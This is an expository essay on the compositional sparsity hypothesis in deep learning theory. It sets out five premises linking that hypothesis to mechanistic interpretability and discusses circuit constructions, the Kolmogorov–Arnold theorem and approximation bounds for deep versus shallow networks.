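# Compositional sparsity and the assumption that neural networks decompose into simpler parts

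## The hypothesis and the argument from it to interpretability

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure, nearly always some form of gradient descent, starts with random weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The trained network may recognise objects in photographs or continue a text, but the people who trained it usually cannot explain how it does so, and the weights have no labels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the network's procedure from its weights, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program from its compiled binary.

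A function is compositionally sparse when it can be assembled from a moderate number of smaller functions, each taking only a few inputs. Some theorists hold that practically all the tasks on which people train neural networks have this property, and that it explains why deep learning (training networks with many layers) works on inputs with thousands or millions of dimensions. The hypothesis also matters for interpretability. If a task can be broken into small pieces, and a network has learned the task, then perhaps the network can be broken into small pieces too, and a person could understand it one piece at a time. People often make this inference without spelling out its several steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

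### A function with small parts

The target function is the rule that pairs each input with the right output, and the training examples come from it. In photograph classification, for instance, it maps a grid of pixels to a label such as "dog". The learned function is the rule that the trained network computes, which may differ from the target function.

Here is a target function small enough to draw: the largest of eight numbers. One can treat it as a single operation on eight inputs. One can also run it as a knockout tournament, in which x₁ meets x₂, x₃ meets x₄ and so on, and the winners meet in later rounds:

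f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇( h₅( h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄) ), h₆( h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈) ) )

Each h returns the larger of two numbers. Composition means feeding the output of one function into another, and the seven h's are the constituent functions. A constituent function's arity is the number of inputs it takes, here two. A function graph shows which constituent functions feed which others, with arrows that never form a loop. Here the graph is a binary tree, with eight inputs at the bottom, seven nodes above them and one output at the top. Other function graphs need not be trees, since one constituent function can feed several others.

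Suppose that each input can take ten values. A table of the whole function then has 10⁸ rows, but if you know the tree, you need only seven tables of 100 rows each, or 700 rows in total. With sixteen inputs, the single table grows to 10¹⁶ rows, while the tree needs fifteen small tables with 1,500 rows in total. The single table's exponential growth is a simple case of the curse of dimensionality, which for neural networks concerns the number of parameters or training examples needed to approximate a general function.

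The definition used here comes from *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025), a paper arguing that any theory of deep learning must include compositional sparsity. A function of d variables is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many constituent functions, each depending on at most c variables, where c is a small constant. "Polynomially many" means their number grows no faster than some fixed power of d, such as d² or d³. The paper's example has five inputs, and each constituent function takes at most three variables.

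Strictly, the definition applies to families of functions. With d fixed at eight, "polynomial" and "constant" exclude nothing, so the definition has to be checked as d grows. Finding the largest of d numbers takes d − 1 comparisons, so it passes. The definition also doesn't specify which function graph is the right one. A chain that compares x₁ with x₂, then the winner with x₃, and so on, would find the largest of eight numbers just as well as the tournament, and it also has seven constituent functions of arity two. Nor does the definition require the constituent functions to mean anything to anyone.

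Three other properties have similar names. A network has sparse weights when most of its possible connections are absent or zero. It has sparse activations when only a few of its units are active on any one input, although a different few may be active on the next. It is modular when its units fall into groups with many connections inside each group and few between them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate aims one might pursue in training. All three describe a network, whereas compositional sparsity describes a function, so a densely connected network can compute a compositionally sparse function such as the largest of eight numbers.

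### Features and circuits

When a network processes an input, each neuron produces a number called its activation. Interpretability researchers look in these activations for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. The easiest case is a neuron that responds to one recognisable thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) searched for such neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on more than a million labelled photographs in a thousand categories. To guess what a neuron responds to, researchers can collect the photographs that activate it most strongly, or generate an image that does. Olah and colleagues found neurons for edges and patches of texture in early layers, curves in later layers, and eyes, wheels and windows in layers deeper still.

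A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. To find circuits in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues started from neurons whose roles they thought they knew and followed the strong weights backwards. These led from a dog-head detector to detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and from a car detector to detectors for wheels and windows. The edge detectors that contribute to wheels also contribute to faces and buildings. On this basis, they proposed three claims for the field to pursue: that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models.

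The dog-head circuit looks very much like a piece of a function graph, with one constituent function and four inputs. This resemblance depends partly on the method, which traces the strong weights and leaves out the many weak ones that a neuron in a large network has. The low arity is therefore a property of the researcher's summary, and only approximately of the neuron. The label can also be wrong, since a neuron that fires for dog heads might be a snout detector with a wide field of view.

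Many neurons cannot be labeled because they respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and the most common explanation for them is superposition. A layer of a thousand neurons has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that overlap slightly. If each feature is present on few inputs, the network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. The only drawback is some interference when two features with overlapping directions occur together. Under this scheme, each neuron contributes to many features. If this explanation is right, neurons are the wrong parts to study, and researchers have to recover the directions.

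A sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network with two layers, does this. The first layer turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. The second reconstructs the original activations by adding up the corresponding directions from a learned dictionary. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few non-zero entries, in the hope that each dictionary direction will match one feature. But in one test that Sharkey and colleagues describe, researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions, and the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. Dictionary directions also differ from the constituent functions that compositional sparsity is about. The directions correspond to values that travel along the arrows of a function graph, while the constituent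 functions sit at the nodes, in the weights, and finding them takes further work.

### Why interpretability needs parts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022) later gave a general reason for wanting a decomposition. He points out that the curse of dimensionality is a problem for people studying a network as well as for the training procedure. The space of possible inputs is far too large to inspect. Considering only realistic inputs helps only to a limited extent, because a realistic photograph can still vary in many ways (any object might enter the picture from any side).

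Programmers who reverse-engineer software face the same kind of input space, and they succeed by reading the code, whose length does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The weights of a network are likewise a finite description of everything it does. But to read a line such as y = x + 5, one must know what x and y stand for. In a network, the counterparts of x and y are activations, which are lists of thousands of numbers, so the curse of dimensionality applies to them too. Programmers avoid this problem by dividing the computer's memory into variables that they can think about separately. Olah concludes that interpretability researchers must likewise break activations into pieces that can be understood independently. He considers this more important than modularity, since a program whose memory does not divide into coherent variables would be much harder to follow than even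 a program written as one giant function.

Olah shows that this approach needs such pieces, but he explicitly assumes that they exist. It is also not quite clear what the pieces are. He rejects defining a feature as any function of the input, because a "car and cat detector" would then count as much as a car detector. He prefers to call features the independent units into which a representation decomposes, but admits that this is fuzzy. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still listed the nature of features among the field's main open questions. Compositional sparsity is attractive here because it offers a reason why the pieces should exist.

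### Deep learning as program synthesis

Zach Furman's LessWrong essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) proposes that deep learning succeeds because training amounts to a workable search for simple programs that explain the data. He defines a program as a solution made of simple pieces, each operating on few inputs, which is close to the definition given above. He limits the inputs because a piece that took the whole input might just be a lookup table. He compares this search to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of learning that considers every program consistent with the data and favours short ones, but that no computer can carry out.

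His direct evidence is the circuits found inside InceptionV1 and the trigonometric method found inside a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face. His indirect evidence is that networks can handle high-dimensional inputs, that they generalise even though they could memorise their training data, and that networks of different designs often learn similar representations.

Furman claims no originality for the idea and calls the essay a snapshot of a hypothesis. He grants that his examples show what networks can learn but not how often they learn it, and that results this clean are very rare. He attributes the rarity to the level of description. Neuroscientists' methods, applied to the transistors of a microprocessor running Atari games, failed to reveal how it worked, even though it certainly had a program. This reply is reasonable, but it means that a network that looks like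 a mess no longer counts against the hypothesis. Furman also describes a conceptual gap. Programs are discrete while weights vary continuously, so one can gradually change a network that runs one program into a network that runs another without passing any point at which the program changed. Nobody yet has a definition of "program" that accounts for this.

One reader of the essay, Artemy, objected that a network is already a program and that all networks of the same design have the same length, so "finding short programs" must really mean finding simple functions. He added that generalisation depends only on the function, so a lookup table and a trigonometric method that compute the same function generalise equally well. Furman answered that an "effective program" lies between the weights and the function. Gradient descent acts on a network's implementation, so two networks that compute the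 same function can develop differently if training continues. He conceded that defining "effective program" precisely is an unsolved problem. Both seem to have a point, because they want to explain different things. Artemy's account may be enough to explain why networks perform well on new inputs, but it is not enough to explain how a particular network works.

Other comments concerned the search itself. One reader recalled an experiment, from a paper he could no longer find, in which a network had to combine the answers to several simple image questions into a single yes or no. Learning stalled at about four questions, but reached twenty when the intermediate answers were included as training targets. Furman himself noted that pseudorandom functions have compact programs, but that if gradient descent could find those programs in reasonable time, it would break modern cryptography. Artemy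 also doubted that simplicity alone could explain generalisation, given how much it depends on a network's design and the augmentation of its training data. A commenter with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory found the central thesis almost obvious, but expected networks to be about as modular as living things, "with a lot of crazy coupling and fragility". That may be the most awkward of these remarks for interpretability, because the commenter accepted that networks find compositional solutions and still expected them to be hard to take apart.

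Compositional sparsity has since appeared in formal work on interpretability too. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) names it as one of two principles under which restructuring a network into simpler parts should also make it easier to interpret.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the route from the hypothesis to understandable networks has five premises.

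1. *The tasks are compositionally sparse.* The target functions behind images, language and the rest must have function graphs of manageable size and low arity. Danhofer and colleagues prove this for every function that a computer can compute efficiently. So general a result makes the premise easy to accept, and also raises the question of how much it says about any particular task.

2. *Deep networks can represent such functions cheaply.* The number of parameters must grow moderately with the number of inputs. Approximation theorems give this for networks whose layout follows the function graph. They establish that suitable weights exist, and nothing about how to get them.

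3. *Training finds the parts.* Gradient descent, given examples of inputs and outputs, must arrive at weights that compute the constituent functions. Correct outputs alone are not enough for this premise. Danhofer and colleagues list it as an open question whether gradient descent can discover such structure without help from the network's design or from extra constraints.

4. *Researchers can identify the parts from the network.* Somebody who has the weights must be able to recover the parts, and two people who use sound methods should recover the same parts, or at least compatible ones. The tournament and the chain show why this could fail. One function can have many function graphs, and it is unknown what determines which of them, if any, a network adopts.

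5. *People can understand the parts and their wiring.* Low arity gives no guarantee of meaning, and a graph of a billion simple nodes may be beyond anyone's grasp. A computer processor consists of gates with a few inputs each, and a complete list of the gates would not tell a reader what the machine is doing.

Premises 1 and 2 are part of the theory of why deep learning is possible, and one can accept both without any view on interpretability. The other three premises connect that theory to interpretability. If any of those three is false, the argument fails, though its conclusion might still be true for another reason, for instance because engineers deliberately trained a network to have readable parts.

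### The task, the learned function and the internals

Much of the confusion around this argument comes from failing to distinguish the claims that the task decomposes, that the learned function decomposes, and that the network's internals decompose. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The task and the learned function can differ because a network may fit its examples using a rule that nobody intended. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide more than by their shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Decomposing fish recognition into detecting fins, gills and a tail would be correct for the task but would misdescribe what such a classifier computes.

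A network's internals can differ in structure from the function it has learned, even when the network makes no mistakes. Two networks could both return the largest of eight numbers, each of which can take ten values, with one running the tournament and the other storing all hundred million answers. The function decomposes into seven comparisons, but a researcher who examined the second network would find no comparisons in it. Gauderis and colleagues call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A description of the tournament would meet both standards for the first network but only the behavioural one for the second.

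The claim that the learned function decomposes is also almost trivial in the formal sense. A network computes weighted sums and passes them through simple fixed functions, and one can split any weighted sum into additions of two numbers at a time. So every network of reasonable size computes a function with a large graph of tiny steps, even if its weights are random. Furman distinguishes his hypothesis from this claim. He compares the network's design to a grid of blank, configurable logic components and the weights to the configuration that turns the grid into a particular device, and his hypothesis is about that device. Interpretability therefore needs an internal decomposition, which divides the computation that this particular network performs into parts much coarser than single additions, so that people can understand it.

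Even careful writers can confuse these levels. Danhofer and colleagues' theorems concern functions, but they cite an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, as support for the view that compositional sparsity is a reality in current models. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model formed an internal representation of Texas before answering Austin. The experiment does show an intermediate step inside one network on one kind of question, but the theorems would still be true if the model had memorised the answer.

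## Which functions are built from small parts

Premise 1 concerns only the tasks. Because Danhofer and colleagues' theorem is so general, the first thing to check is which functions lack compositional sparsity. If hardly any function of practical interest lacks it, then finding it in image recognition is unsurprising. Most of the work on this premise comes from Tomaso Poggio's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

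### Functions that pass and functions that fail

A function can be built from small parts without needing a deep network. For example, the sum of d numbers is compositionally sparse because it can be computed with d − 1 additions of two numbers each. Depth doesn't help here, because a single neuron computes a weighted sum of all its inputs and can add the d numbers with every weight set to one.

Replacing each addition with a multiplication leaves the function graph unchanged, but depth now helps a great deal. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep*, treat the product as the prototype of a compositional function. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, gives the example of multiplying eight numbers, which a narrow four-layer network can do in pairs but a shallow network would need exponentially many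 neurons to do. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick (2017), in *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?*, state that a single hidden layer needs 2ⁿ neurons to multiply n numbers, or 256 for eight.

Parity is the function that returns 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1. A chain of two-input gates computes it, each gate returning 1 when its two inputs differ, so twenty bits take nineteen gates. Yet flipping any single bit of any input changes the answer. Small parts are thus compatible with an output that is sensitive to everything at once. (Parity is also notoriously hard for gradient descent to learn, which matters for premise 3.)

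A Boolean function can be easy to compute even if writing it as a polynomial takes many terms. Poggio (2023) remarks in *How Deep Sparse Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* that a Boolean function with every possible term is clearly not efficiently computable, but the function AND, which is true only when all its inputs are true, is a counterexample. With true coded as +1 and false as −1, AND on twenty inputs is proportional to (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + x₂₀). Multiplying this out gives more than a million terms, one for every subset of the inputs, but nineteen two-input gates can compute the function.

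By contrast, a random truth table is very unlikely to have a small Boolean circuit (a network of gates that each compute a simple function of a few bits). Twenty input bits have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. If a coin toss fixes the output for each one, there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible tables. In a circuit with 30,000 gates, each gate computes one of the 16 possible functions of two bits, and each of its inputs comes from one of at most 30,020 places, namely the twenty input bits and the gates. That allows 16 × 30,020² choices per gate, or about 2 to the power of 33.75, and so about 2 to the power of 1,012,000 circuits in total. Fewer than one truth table in 2 to the power of 36,000 therefore has a circuit of this size or smaller.

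Claude Shannon published this kind of counting argument in 1949. For forty-bit inputs, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 15 billion gates, while parity needs 39. The bound keeps growing exponentially, so a typical family of random truth tables is not compositionally sparse. The argument proves that the overwhelming majority of functions lack this property, but it does not identify a particular one. It is extremely hard to prove that a specific function has no small Boolean circuit, so a proof that image recognition lacks the property is unlikely, even if image recognition does lack it.

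The last case is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a message of practically any length into 256 bits that look random. To make it infeasible to work back from the output to the message, its designers repeated simple operations (additions of 32-bit numbers, shifts and bit-by-bit logic) many times. SHA-256 splits a message into blocks of 512 bits and applies the same 64 rounds to each block. The number of gates therefore grows only in proportion to the message's length, so SHA-256 easily passes the test. Ciphers such as AES pass for the same reason, since they also repeat rounds of small operations.

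### How a program becomes a function graph

Hash functions pass because a computer can evaluate them quickly, which by the theorem is always enough. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits on one cell at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, and a fixed list of rules determines which symbol it writes, which state it enters and whether the head moves one cell left or right. A function is efficiently computable if some Turing machine computes it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Ordinary computers are faster by at most a polynomial factor, so they can efficiently compute the same functions.

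The first step is to write the machine's whole run as a table. The top row shows the starting tape, with the input on it, and each row below shows the tape one step later. In each row, the cell where the head sits also records the machine's state.

The content of any cell below the table's top row depends on only three cells in the row above. For example, the cell in column 417 after 612 steps depends on the cells in columns 416, 417 and 418 after 611 steps. If the head was on none of those three, the symbol in column 417 has not changed and the head cannot have arrived there, because it moves only one column per step. If the head was on one of them, the machine's rules determine the outcome. The same small rule with three inputs therefore fills in every cell below the top row.

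The last step is to turn the cells into bits. Each cell holds a symbol and either one of the machine's states or no head, so a machine with three symbols and ten states has 3 × 11 = 33 possible cell contents, which fit in six bits. The rule then turns eighteen bits into six, using a number of two-input gates that depends on the machine but not on the length of the input. Placing one copy of these gates at each cell of the table and wiring it to the copies above gives a Boolean circuit whose bottom row contains the answer.

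In 1,000 steps the head can move at most 1,000 cells. If the tape extends in only one direction, the table has about 1,000 columns and 1,000 rows below the top one, which makes about a million copies of the rule. If each copy takes 100 gates, the Boolean circuit has about 100 million gates. In general, the circuit's size grows as T², where T is the number of steps. Since T is polynomial in the input length, T² is too.

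Danhofer and colleagues rely on a tighter textbook construction that needs a number of gates proportional to T log T. This construction usually rearranges the machine so that the head's position at each step no longer depends on the input, which means only the cells near the head need new gates. For 1,000 steps, T log₂ T is about 10,000, again multiplied by a constant that depends on the machine. They then replace any gate that has many inputs with a tree of two-input gates. For example, an AND of twelve inputs becomes eleven two-input ANDs.

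The resulting function graph describes the run of a machine. Every node applies the same rule, and a single node might compute, for example, the content of column 417 after 612 steps. A universal Turing machine runs any program written on its tape, so its graph is a grid with the same rule at each node, whether the program sorts names or recognises dogs. Only the program text in the top row and the size of the grid differ between tasks. The theorem therefore guarantees small parts, but its proof does not show that they reflect the structure of the task.

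### What has to grow

The papers differ on when the theorem was proved. Poggio stated it in his 2023 memo, with a proof he credits to a suggestion from Eran Malach. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, restated it as a simple observation and referred readers to the memo for the proof. A year later, Danhofer and colleagues, including Poggio, described the 2024 statement as a conjecture that they were now proving.

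The versions differ in substance too. Poggio and Fraser mainly consider functions of real numbers, and they require Lipschitz continuity, meaning the output can change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input. In their version, the number of inputs, d, grows, as in their example of detecting a car in a sequence of larger and larger images. The limit on arity must hold for the whole sequence, although they would also accept a weaker definition in which arity grows as slowly as log d. Danhofer and colleagues prove the case for functions of bits, where a Turing machine's time limit has a clear meaning, and simply equate efficiently computable real-valued functions with that case.

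Poggio's paper of October 2025, which lists the language model GPT-5 as its second author, deals with real numbers more explicitly. A Turing machine cannot read infinitely many digits, so the paper rounds each input to n bits and requires an answer accurate to m bits. The number of inputs stays fixed while the precision grows. For each choice of n and m, there is a Boolean circuit of size polynomial in n + m whose gates take at most three inputs. A small neural subnetwork can then replace each gate. Poggio's *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a draft written with the help of Gemini and ChatGPT, likewise separates a "safe" result for a discrete grid from a conditional one for continuous functions.

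All these versions require input size or precision to grow, because every function satisfies the definition when both are fixed. This is awkward for interpretability, because a trained network has a fixed input size and precision. To apply the definition, we have to treat the network as one member of a series that takes larger images or more precise numbers, and we could choose that series in several ways.

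Poggio and Fraser also claim the converse, which would make compositional sparsity and efficient computability equivalent. This claim needs more care, because a family of functions could have a small but unrelated Boolean circuit for each input length, and there might then be no single efficient program for all lengths. The October 2025 paper mentions this issue and notes that an efficient procedure can generate the Boolean circuits in its construction. The gap doesn't affect Premise 1, which needs only the claim that functions with efficient programs can be built from small parts.

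### Why the parts must be well behaved

When the inputs are real numbers, a limit on arity alone doesn't exclude any function, because a single real number can hold any amount of information. For example, a function of two variables can interleave the digits of 0.123 and 0.456 to give 0.142536, from which you can recover both. Seven such steps pack eight numbers into one, and a final function of one variable can recover the eight numbers and return any function of them. So every function of eight real numbers has a function graph with eight nodes and an arity of at most two.

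Interleaving is not continuous, since a tiny change in an input can make the packed number jump. One might hope that insisting on continuous parts would block the trick, but Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in 1957 that it does not. By their theorem, one can write every continuous function of d variables, each between 0 and 1, as

f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σ_q g_q( Σ_p h_pq(x_p) ), with q running from 1 to 2d + 1 and p from 1 to d.

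Each g and each h is a continuous function of one variable. The h's are the same for every f, and only the g's change. Eight inputs require 136 inner functions, 17 outer functions and 135 additions of two numbers, or 288 constituent functions in total. For d inputs, the total grows only as d². If the definition is taken literally, every continuous function is therefore compositionally sparse. Poggio states this as a theorem in the 2023 memo but notes that the constituent functions are not smooth.

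A simple example of the same idea is xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², which builds multiplication out of sums and squares. Squaring is smooth, but Vitushkin and Henkin proved that the inner functions of the general theorem must be highly non-smooth. Requiring smooth parts would not fix this, because Vitushkin had proved in 1954 that, for any r, some functions of several variables have r continuous derivatives but are not compositions of functions of fewer variables that also have r continuous derivatives.

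The interleaved digits show why such a decomposition is of little use. If each of the eight inputs has three digits, the packed number has 24, so a table of the final one-variable function needs 10²⁴ rows, as many as a table of the original function. The function graph is small only because one node contains all the complexity. The outer functions in the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem play much the same role. For real-valued functions, a useful definition must therefore require smooth or Lipschitz parts. The alternative is to count bits, as the October 2025 paper does, so that each node can take in only a few bits at a time.

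### A property that nearly everything has

Even a network with random weights computes its function in small steps, so the theorem covers every series of finite-precision networks whose size grows only polynomially with the size of the input. In *A Perspective*, Poggio (2026) accepts that any function an AI model computes must have a representation made of such steps, "even if that structure is not explicit in the trained architecture".

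Compositional sparsity alone cannot distinguish networks that people can explain from networks that they cannot. This follows from the theorem, though Danhofer and colleagues do not draw the inference. Hash functions are also compositionally sparse, yet their designers deliberately made the output look unrelated to the input. People understand SHA-256 from its published design, and could hardly have worked it out from its inputs and outputs.

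Polynomial bounds also allow very large graphs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the square of that is about 23 billion. A series of function graphs that reaches 23 billion unrelated nodes at this size could still satisfy the definition, but it would not help anyone understand image recognition.

Even the weak version of premise 1 is not guaranteed for the task itself. The learned function is efficiently computable because a computer runs it, but the target function might not be. Suppose a web page gives a very long number followed by its two prime factors. An ideal text predictor would have to name the factors straight after reading the number, and nobody knows an efficient way for ordinary computers to find them. Such passages are so rare that failing on them barely affects a network's overall performance. But the example suggests that premise 1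 holds for good approximations to some target functions, and perhaps not for the exact functions. Danhofer and colleagues are suitably cautious, calling the property "highly likely present in all current learning problems".

### The stronger claim about natural tasks

The argument for interpretability requires a stronger claim, that natural tasks have relatively few parts, that these parts are smooth, and that the same parts recur within and across tasks. Unlike the weak claim, this one could easily be false. Poggio wrote in the 2023 memo that his key claim "is about the world", meaning the tasks that networks could try to learn.

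One argument for the stronger claim comes from physics. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick point out that the functions that occur in physics are far simpler than arbitrary ones. The basic equations mostly involve low-degree polynomials, and things interact mainly with their neighbours. Data also tend to arise in stages, each fairly simple given the one before. If a photograph results from many small local steps, a function of photographs may well have a function graph with small local parts.

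These steps run from causes to data, but a network that recognises objects has to go from data back to causes. Hashing a message with SHA-256 is also a sequence of simple steps, and nobody has a practical way to reverse it. Image formation is presumably much easier to reverse, since optics was not designed to hide the objects in a scene. But that is an additional assumption about the world, which does not follow from the locality of physics.

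Images and language also look hierarchical. Objects consist of parts, sentences of words, and words of syllables. Poggio and colleagues first used the word "compositional" for functions in this sense, which they note is narrower than the mathematical one. They tested the value of this structure on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an ordinary five-layer convolutional network, in which each neuron takes input from only a three-by-three patch of the layer below and the same weights are used at every position. Another network had the same small patches but separate weights at each position. They also trained fully connected networks of two and five layers, in which each neuron takes input from the whole layer below. Both networks with small patches did clearly better than the fully connected ones, and Poggio and colleagues concluded that the advantage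 comes mainly from the patches and not from the shared weights.

This is reasonable evidence that small local parts suit photographs. It is less encouraging for the idea of reusable parts, because using the same weights at every position is the most obvious form of reuse. The networks benefited from the particular layout of the function graph, which neither the formal definition nor the theorem covers. Shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way would leave the target function exactly as compositionally sparse as before, since only the names of the inputs would change. But pixels that belong together would no longer be neighbours, so the small patches would probably lose their advantage.

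For language, Poggio and Fraser conjecture that one can predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from a few of the tokens before it. To complete "The red apple fell from the", a model needs mainly "apple", "fell" and "from". This is plausible, but it is not quite the same as low arity, because the arrows in a function graph are fixed, while the words that matter change from one sentence to the next. Choosing them may require looking at all of the words. A function that makes this choice can still be built from small parts, as any efficient function can, but the example does not show that it has few of them.

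Poggio and Fraser see something similar in mathematics, where each line of a proof follows from a few established facts. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had asked why people can find proofs at all, given that the general problem is computationally intractable. Poggio and Fraser suggest, only as an intuition, that the theorems people care about are those with a sparse route from known statements. They also grant that the next line may not be obvious from the few facts it rests on, which means that finding a step can take a long search even when checking it is a small operation.

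Poggio and colleagues also proposed a different explanation in 2017, that tasks look compositional because of how the cortex is wired. The visual cortex is strongly hierarchical, which on this view makes people good at problems with the same kind of structure. These are then the problems that people notice, write about and label data for.

These explanations have different consequences for interpretability. If physics is responsible, networks trained on protein structures or weather records should have small, smooth target functions as often as networks trained on labelled photographs. If the cortex is responsible, the best cases should be those where human judgement shaped the data, and the parts might match human concepts. We would then have less reason to expect readable parts in a network that predicts the weather.

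### What would count against the stronger claim

In the January 2026 perspective, Poggio adds a testable prediction about transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. It applies to their feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. He argues that if the constituent functions have arity k, each row or column of the weight matrices in these layers needs only about k non-zero entries, however wide the network is. Engineers should then be able to delete the other weights with very little retraining. He mentions evidence that some large language models still work well after the removal of up to 99% of their weights, but he doesn't name a study.

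The prediction does not follow from the theorem, which guarantees only that some sparse function graph computes the same function as the network. Poggio himself says that the trained network need not display that graph. The test therefore tells us more about the network's internals than about the task. Even with 99% of its weights removed, a neuron with 10,000 inputs keeps a hundred, far more than an arity of two or three. A more informative test would be to double the network's width and see whether the number of weights each neuron needs stays at a hundred or also doubles. Doubling would count against the prediction, though superposition could be the reason, because a neuron that reads a few overlapping features may need many weights to do so.

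Poggio is also unsure whether the theory covers every function of the brain. He considers language, abstraction and reasoning natural candidates for efficient computation, but emotions, drives and the regulation of the body may depend on tightly coupled processes that no digital computer can simulate efficiently. If so, those functions would fail even the weak test. In the draft lectures, he devotes a chapter to reusability as a further constraint, because a function usually has many sparse decompositions. This amounts to admitting that the original property is too weak on its own.

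Some of what language models learn fits the stronger claim badly. No general rule gives the capital of a country, so the best function graph for that question is more or less a lookup table with one row per country. The graph may well need only a few reusable parts to look up facts and put them into sentences, but it has to grow with the number of facts, because Shannon's argument applies to arbitrary facts just as it does to coin tosses. A language model's task is therefore probably a mixture, and the stronger claim is more plausible for grammar than for arbitrary facts.

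The history of hand-written vision programs is some evidence about the size of the function graph for vision. Programmers tried for decades to recognise objects by detecting edges, assembling them into parts and assembling the parts into objects, but trained networks decisively overtook these programs from about 2012. The hierarchy that people can describe in words evidently leaves out much of what the task requires. This does not refute the stronger claim, since the missing parts may also be smooth and reusable, but it suggests that there are many more of them than one would expect from textbook examples like wheels and windows.

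## Why deep networks can represent such functions cheaply

According to premise 2, if a task has a function graph of small, smooth parts, a deep network can compute it with a moderate number of parameters. This is the best supported of the five premises, because mathematicians have proved several versions of it.

### The theorem and its arithmetic

Mhaskar and Poggio published the central theorem in 2016, and Poggio and colleagues restated it a year later. It compares how many units a shallow network and a deep network need to come within ε of the target function on every possible input. The shallow network has one layer of units between input and output. The deep network copies the function graph, with a small shallow network in place of each constituent function. The number of units depends on the function's smoothness m, which is how many times it can be differentiated with the derivatives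 staying continuous and below a fixed bound. For the hardest functions of d inputs, a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−d/m) units. If the function graph is a binary tree, a deep network with the same tree needs on the order of (d − 1)ε^(−2/m) units.

For eight inputs, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs 10⁸ units and the deep one needs 7 × 10² = 700, ignoring constant factors. Each unit in the shallow network has ten parameters (eight input weights, a threshold and an output weight), while each unit in the deep network has four, because it has only two input weights. The shallow network therefore has about a billion parameters, and the deep one has 2,800.

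The exponents come from counting the cells in a grid that covers the inputs. With m = 1, the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, so one number per cell is accurate enough if the cells are about 0.1 wide. If each input runs from 0 to 1, that makes ten cells per input and 10⁸ in all. With m = 2, the network can fit a sloping plane in each cell, and the error shrinks with the square of the cell's width, so the cells can be about 0.32 wide and 10⁴ are enough. In general, the width is ε^(1/m), which gives ε^(−d/m) cells. The hardest functions have a small bump or dip in every cell, chosen independently, and a network has to store every choice.

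The tree needs fewer units because each node, like each of the tournament's seven small tables, takes only two inputs, and a grid over two inputs has only 100 cells. In the lecture slides *Sparse Compositionality*, Poggio (2025) treats a small photograph as 1,000 inputs, for which the shallow estimate is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ units. A binary tree over 1,000 inputs would need 99,900.

Smoothness, like depth, can reduce the number of units a network needs. With eight inputs and m = 8, the estimates are 10 units for the shallow network and about 12 for the tree, so the tree has no advantage. Depth helps when the function is rough relative to its number of inputs.

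The number of units needed for a general function graph is the sum over its nodes, or about s·ε^(−k/m) for s constituent functions of arity k and smoothness m. Four nodes of arity three need about 4,000 units at the same accuracy, while a single node of arity six needs a million and would dominate the total for any graph that contained it. Splitting a function can also help without reducing the number of inputs. Poggio and colleagues give the example |x² − y²|, which has a crease wherever x equals y or −y, so m = 1 and a shallow network needs about 100 units. The crease comes entirely from the absolute value, which takes one input, while x² − y² is smooth, so a network that computes x² − y² and then takes the absolute value needs only about ten.

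### How fair the comparison is

The shallow estimate is for the hardest function of smoothness m, whatever its structure, while the deep estimate is for functions that have the tree. Poggio and colleagues acknowledge this difference, explaining that a shallow network cannot use the tree and so must approximate a tree function as it would any other function of eight inputs. But some tree functions, such as the sum of eight numbers, are easy for shallow networks too. Danhofer and colleagues obscure this point when they summarise the theorem as saying that shallow networks require on the order of ε^(−d) parameters for a compositionally sparse function.

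For functions without structure, the number of parameters a deep network needs also grows exponentially with d. In *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, Nagler and Langer (2026) prove a bound by which a very deep, narrow network can roughly halve the exponent by storing many values in the digits of a few numbers. This reduces the count in the example to 10⁴ parameters.

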